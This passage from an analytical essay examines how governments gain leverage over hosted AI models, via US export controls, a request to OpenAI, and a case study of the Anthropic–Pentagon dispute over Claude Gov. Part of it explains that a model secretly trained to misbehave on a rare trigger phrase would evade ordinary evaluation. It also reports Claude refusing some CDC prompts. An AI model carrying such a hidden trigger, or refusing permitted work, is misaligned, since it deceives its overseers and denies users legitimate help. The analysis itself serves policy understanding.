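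Congress has also acted as though BIS lacks the power to regulate remote access. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate it (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill was still going through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The bill doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

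The department has two main replies. The first is that giving a rival access to Claude's answers may amount to giving it part of the technology, through distillation. The Harvard article counters that engineers can also work back from a finished program to something like its source code, with difficulty, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. The second reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the controlled answers from the rest.

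Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter targets the models themselves and names no controlled items that the models' answers might help someone make, which weakens the second reply. Judging by the published law, the doubts look stronger than the defence, at least for people using the model inside the United States.

No court has ruled on the government's theory. Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government never had to defend its theory to a judge and can use it again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal.

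In November the bureau took a safer legal route to a related aim. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chips are exported physical objects, so the rule doesn't depend on treating an answer as an export. It also gives the American government some say over servers in other countries, so a country that insists on having the data centre at home may still need American permission for the chips in it.

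### What customers and foreign governments did

There is little reliable evidence of how customers reacted, and Legion's lawsuit is the clearest case. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". But a plaintiff has reason to claim the largest loss it can, and Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. In the units of the 24-month example, a customer that got 90 a month from Opus 4.8 instead of 100 from Fable 5 would have lost about 6 over the 19 days, plus the trouble of switching, compared with the 720 that the unprepared ministry lost in that example.

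The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models and to consider disabling or rerouting each one. This advice is not evidence that companies followed it.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that countries in this position will have strong reasons to build their own models or find less restrictive partners. The prediction is reasonable, and Emerson's theory would support it, but the article gives no example of a government that had done either.

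Some customers may well have moved to open-weight models because of the shutdown. Growth in the use of these models wouldn't prove it, because firms also choose them for price and quality, as some told the House committees. A hosting company's report that many customers had switched out of fear would be weak evidence too, because it would also advertise the company's service. Better evidence would be a contract or procurement decision made after 12 June that gives the shutdown as a reason. Governments buy slowly, so their decisions may not be visible until 2027.

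### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. The White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

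OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI submitted names and officials responded to them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the best path to a wide release within weeks.

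The request came with some pressure. The Decoder cites a report that Lutnick phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after the company had shared its plan with senior officials, and warned him against going ahead until more agencies had agreed. Government experts then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks.

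A government can get a good deal of cooperation from a developer without using any legal power if the developer fears that refusing would bring an order against it. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that no such permission was "required or granted" and correctly pointed out that an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. But Altman had just watched Anthropic lose its best models to a government order on a Friday evening. Suppose a two-week delay does OpenAI 2 units of harm and an order like Anthropic's would do 20. OpenAI should then accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than 10 percentage points.

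The arrangement is now less improvised but hardly more open. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing leading models but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies that followed it could share their models with other governments.

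### Does hosting strengthen the state more than the developer?

A government can often make a stronger threat against a foreign user than a single developer can, because it can close off the user's alternatives. Suppose the unprepared ministry in the 24-month example, which stands to gain 300 from a forbidden use, uses an American model from abroad. If one American developer cuts it off, it can move to an equally good American rival, so its expected loss is only 180 and it goes ahead. If the American government orders every American developer to cut it off, its best substitute may be an open-weight model worth 80 a month instead of 100. Its expected loss is then 360, which gives it a reason to stop.

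The government's power can also weaken the developer's own threats. If a ministry has no good American rival to turn to, its expected loss from a violation is 360, which exceeds the 300 it would gain, so the developer's threat works. But if there is a 20% chance that the American government will end the service whatever the ministry does, a violation affects whether the ministry loses service only in the other 80% of cases. *p* then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the expected loss falls to 288, less than the gain. The ministry may also start preparing a substitute, which lowers *L*. A host state that interrupts service unpredictably thus makes it harder for the developer to enforce its rules, and in time reduces its own leverage over foreign users.

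A government can also use its control over access against domestic opponents. If officials approve each customer, they could keep the best models from a newspaper, an opposition party's lawyers or a state government that is suing them. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that a system without published criteria or appeals invites this kind of discrimination. There is no public evidence that officials chose GPT-5.6's first users for political reasons.

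The comparison changes when the ruler who wants to misuse the model governs the developer's own country. Unless that ruler has a static copy of the model, they need the developer's cooperation, and the developer can resist in several ways.

A developer can challenge the government in court. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation that followed its dispute with the Pentagon, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". That ruling came about six months after the designation, whereas the June order took effect within hours, and a strong legal case is less useful to a company that cannot wait for a ruling. In June Anthropic complied and negotiated, and a customer sued instead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which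 Bove thinks gave it a reason to avoid open hostility with the administration.

Anthropic could also publicise the order, and did so the same evening. Is-informed letters usually stay private, so without the announcement customers might have taken the shutdown for a technical fault. A government can make publicity harder by forbidding disclosure, as it can with American national security letters, which demand customer records. Refusing an informal request also gains time, although not much in this case. Anthropic reportedly declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the order came three days after the launch.

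Staff can refuse an order, but how much that matters depends on the order. Switching a model off takes a few people with the right accounts. Continuing an existing service takes even less, since staff need only leave it running. Training a model to obey one ruler takes many specialists and probably weeks of work, during which some can resign, leak the plan or do the job badly. A government can therefore make an unwilling company shut off a model or keep it running much more easily than it can make the company train a new one.

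In June, hosting seems to have given the American government more power over foreign users than it gave Anthropic. But at home, hosting still gives the company, its staff and the courts a chance to obstruct a ruler, which they would not have if the ruler held a copy of the weights.

### What a state can still do about open weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick could have ordered it on 12 June to stop distributing them, but he could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. The US government also could not have recalled Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that reproduced the Amazon researchers' demonstration.

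A state has more power over a model before its weights are published than after. The Harvard article notes that American export rules exempt software that is already widely available. A government that wants to control a model's weights would therefore do best to act while only the developer has them. The Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

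After a model's weights are published, a state can still act against anyone it can identify. It can tell its cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would affect most people who can't afford the hardware to run it themselves. It can forbid government contractors to use the model, as the House chairmen proposed for Chinese ones, or fine companies that build it into their products. It can also restrict exports of the chips that large models need. These measures could greatly reduce the use of an open-weight model inside the country, but they would have little effect on a foreign ministry that has already downloaded the weights and owns the chips.

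## A worked assessment: Claude on Pentagon networks, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon's secure systems ran a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not reach. This put the department in much the same position as a ministry that has downloaded a model's weights, although Anthropic has never published Claude's. After a dispute between the two sides in early 2026, Anthropic's lawsuits put sworn descriptions of this arrangement on the public record, which makes it an unusually good case for trying out the six questions.

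### The dispute in dates

Anthropic sued in two courts, the US District Court for the Northern District of California and the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin heard the California case, and most of these dates come from her August order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the D.C. Circuit case.

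| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude |
| March 2025 | The department begins using Claude Gov, models made for national security users |
| July 2025 | Anthropic wins a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The department demands "all lawful uses"; Anthropic gives up most of its restrictions but keeps two |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
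| 26 February | Anthropic refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designations, under two different laws |
| 5 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic files both lawsuits |
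| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures before her court |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, if possible by the full D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic kept two restrictions, which forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. Both restrictions had always been part of the department's terms, so the department was seeking the change.

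By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are modest evidence, since appeals courts turn down most requests for a full-court rehearing.

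### Who held the weights

Anthropic's part in a deployment ended when it handed the model to the department or one of its main contractors. It kept the original weights but could not open, alter or shut down the copy it had handed over. Claude Gov was therefore a static copy, even though it reached the department through companies such as Amazon and Palantir.

Whoever administered the machines could still have switched the model off. If a cloud company administered them, Anthropic might have asked that company to stop the model. But nothing in Lin's order suggests that any such company had promised to act on such a request.

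### What Anthropic could see and stop

The district court describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The monitoring in Claude Gov was much weaker. The software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores.

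Anthropic relied mainly on its usage policy, which was looser for the department than for commercial customers. It allowed offensive hacking, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The business partners whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to the policy, so if an analyst had used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic's most obvious legal claim would probably have been against one of those partners.

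One episode shows how little Anthropic could do even if somebody told it how the department was using Claude. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software, though he identified nothing the company had done to stop the use.

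Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. He repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he left it out and discussed only the risks of future updates. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

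Lin's technical findings rest largely on declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in showing that the company had no kill switch. But the department produced no evidence that they were wrong, even though it had access to the deployed systems, was auditing Anthropic's software for malicious code, and had a strong motive to contradict them.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations. He later traced this claim to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of Anthropic's two restrictions. Even if the department had accepted such a rule, it could have gone ahead without calling, and Anthropic would probably not have found out.

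### What Anthropic could still change

To change the behaviour of a deployed copy of Claude, Anthropic had to train a new model, because it could not patch the copy like ordinary software. The department then decided whether the new model would replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department ran security tests on each new model. Evaluators gave it prompts that resembled its intended work and compared its answers with answers from people and other models. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise the evaluation.

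Such tests catch an open change of behaviour much more reliably than a hidden one. Suppose a new version refused one in five requests to help select targets. If evaluators tried 30 such requests, the chance of seeing no refusals would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. But if somebody at Anthropic had secretly trained the model to give bad answers only when a rare phrase appeared, the same 30 requests would almost certainly not reveal it.

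After the department dropped its claim about shutdowns, it feared this second possibility. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. A rival's engineers could hide a fault in a model just as well.

A model can also obstruct its users without anyone at the company deciding that it should. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government later cited the incident repeatedly in court, though Lin found no sign that the agency had thought the refusals malicious or even careless.

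### What replacing Claude would cost

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors to choose from. He allowed the department six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that the model would have been harder to replace than he implied. By comparison, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. Some agencies apparently didn't know how much they relied on Claude when they were ordered to stop using it. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to work out what depended on the model and what might replace it.

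Having a static copy made replacing Claude much less disruptive for the Pentagon, because the old model could keep working while engineers connected a new one. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the newest Claude is worth 102 to the department in the first month after a break with Anthropic and 2 more each month after that. The best rival is always worth 8 less, and connecting it takes six months.

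If Claude were hosted and Anthropic cut it off at once, the department might get only 40 a month during the six-month transition. Compared with having the newest Claude throughout, it would lose 402 in those months and 144 in the following 18, a total of 546. With a static copy that stays at 100, it loses only 42 during the transition. Its total loss is then 186, about a third as much. (This leaves out the time that officials need to get used to the new model.)

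The threat of withholding new versions would therefore have done little to deter secret misuse. Suppose there was a 5% chance that a journalist or an employee would expose a forbidden use, and a 50% chance that Anthropic would then withhold its next versions. Then *p* is 0.025, and the expected loss is less than 5. Almost any use that somebody in the department really wanted would have been worth that loss.

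In February the department openly told Anthropic which terms it wanted, knowing that it might lose Claude if it insisted on them. Either it valued the freedom to set its own rules more than the improvements it would lose, or it expected Anthropic to give in.

### Who could give Anthropic orders

On 24 February, Hegseth made two opposing threats. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5pm on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply its services without the restrictions.

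The second threat, an order overriding the contract, would have changed less than it seems for the copy already in use. The contract forbade two uses that Anthropic could not block, so the order would have given the department legal cover for things it could already attempt. The order would have mattered more for the next version, especially if the department wanted one that refused less, although unwilling staff could have obstructed the training.

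The department carried out the first threat. Hegseth went beyond the designation and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the American military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this. Although Anthropic was to be banned, Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out.

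The wider ban mattered because the Pentagon was not a very large customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so the Pentagon could have done Anthropic only limited harm by leaving. That may be why the administration used the state's other powers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least 20 times what the agreement could bring in annually.

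Despite these threats, Anthropic did not accept the terms. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", so the department seems to have still wanted a deal. Lin took the email as evidence that the department did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. It also suggests that the department still valued Claude highly.

### Two courts and two laws

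Hegseth's designations carried the same label but rested on different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. Lin reviewed the one made under section 3252, a law specific to military procurement. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review the other, made under section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

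| Point | Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage or other covert subversion | Manipulating the product so that it denies a function |
| Does the motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Access to running copies | Anthropic has none | Not decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version |
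| Milder measures | No evidence that Hegseth considered them | He could choose a complete break |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Afterwards was enough |
| Reason for the exclusion | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber". The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law applies to a supplier's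 actions whatever its motives.

Both courts can therefore accept the same account of the technology. Lin asked whether there was reason to think Anthropic might secretly sabotage a military system, so its intentions and its lack of access both counted in its favour. The majority asked whether Anthropic might, for any reason, deny the department some function of a product. Anthropic could do that when training a new version, even if it has no access to the old one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

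The two courts do disagree on the Constitution. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The public announcements attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael's memo said that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. No one in the department had called the restrictions a security risk in the two years or so they had been in force. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but found that it had not caused the exclusion.

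The record offers some support for each court's view. The same memo says that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. The department might well have dropped Anthropic even without newspaper coverage. It is harder to believe that it would also have tried to stop every military contractor from buying Claude for unrelated work, a measure Lin considered along with the designation.

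The courts also disagree about what an earlier hearing would have achieved. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority concluded that Anthropic could not show harm from the late hearing, because it had already made its case and lost. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding about remote access before anybody acted on it.

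Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and Henderson read the whole list as describing deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the list to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

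Anthropic takes up this point in its rehearing petition, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, some of which sell to the government. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

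The opposing view is that a company whose product is embedded in military systems should not be able to limit lawful operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, calls such limits "a private veto" and argues that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but "veto" overstates Anthropic's power, because its restrictions could not stop the department from using the copy it had.

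The majority's description is largely right for judging leverage. Anthropic regained some influence each time the department needed a new version, but the department could test that version, reject it and buy another company's. If Anthropic used its influence openly, the department would face a supplier with unwelcome terms, which is a normal risk for a buyer. Henderson's reading distinguishes that risk from sabotage, while the majority's treats the two alike.

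### Scoring the levers

The table scores Anthropic's levers over the department as they stood in February 2026. "Absent" means that Anthropic could not use the lever. "Weak" means that Anthropic could try to use the lever, or ask for it in negotiations, but the department could refuse or avoid most of the effect. "Strong" means that using the lever would have deprived the department of something it could not replace within a few months.

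| Lever | During an operation | At contract renewal | At the next model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage review | Absent | Weak | Weak |
| Blocking by a classifier | Absent | Weak | Weak |
| Refusals trained into the model | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Limits written into the contract | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Cut-off of the running copy | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Changing or retiring the running copy | Absent | Absent | Absent |
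| Withholding engineers' help | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Withholding the next version | Absent | Weak | Strong |

During an operation, Anthropic had almost no leverage. The model might refuse a request because of its training, but Anthropic could not add a refusal once the operation had begun. The contract could influence users who read it and cared about it. Anthropic's engineers could decline to help with a problem, but a model already installed and tested might run without their help that day.

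At renewal, Anthropic could ask to read the risk scores or to install software that blocks forbidden requests, and it could refuse to sign without its two restrictions. It did refuse, and it kept refusing despite threats. But the department could keep running the copy it had without Anthropic's signature, and use the following months to bring in a competitor.

Anthropic's influence was greatest when it had a new model that the department wanted. The best evidence comes from after the break. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced its new Mythos model for defensive cyber-security. Within ten days, Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin's order also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying the model.

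There is no public evidence that Anthropic used Mythos to bargain for its two restrictions, so the case shows that Anthropic had leverage but not how well it would have worked. The department's agreements with eight other suppliers in May probably reduced both "strong" scores to "weak" for any new version that rivals can match within a few months.

Better control over Claude Gov would also have carried a legal risk. If Anthropic had been able to read prompts and shut the model down, it could have detected and stopped a forbidden use, but Michael's warning about a shutdown during an operation would have been technically correct. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because that warning was unfounded. OpenAI, which says it runs and updates the safeguards around its own models on classified networks, may find the same defence harder to make.

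### What the refusal achieved

The department kept using its copy of Claude after Anthropic's refusal and planned to do so for up to six more months. Nothing in Lin's order indicates that anyone had used Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not have known if anyone had, and its refusal did not make either use technically harder.

The removal deadline was 1 September, but it is unclear how much of Claude the department had removed by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, whereas government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Her rulings never required the department to keep using Claude or barred it from lawfully switching suppliers.

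Because it refused, Anthropic lost the department as a customer, at least for new work on the department's networks. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the worst losses Anthropic had predicted don't seem to have followed. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, although Lin gave these reports little weight because she had by then suspended many of the measures.

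The department turned to other suppliers, starting with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. Amodei had made this easier by repeatedly offering to help move the department off Claude if it preferred another company. A developer trying to get the most leverage would have made leaving as difficult as possible. His offer suggests that Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid consenting to the two uses, and it succeeded.

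It is less clear whether the refusal will encourage other companies to hold out for similar limits. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but their employers have now seen how much a refusal can harm a company. A rehearing that adopted Henderson's view would reduce that harm, though the department could still buy from another company.
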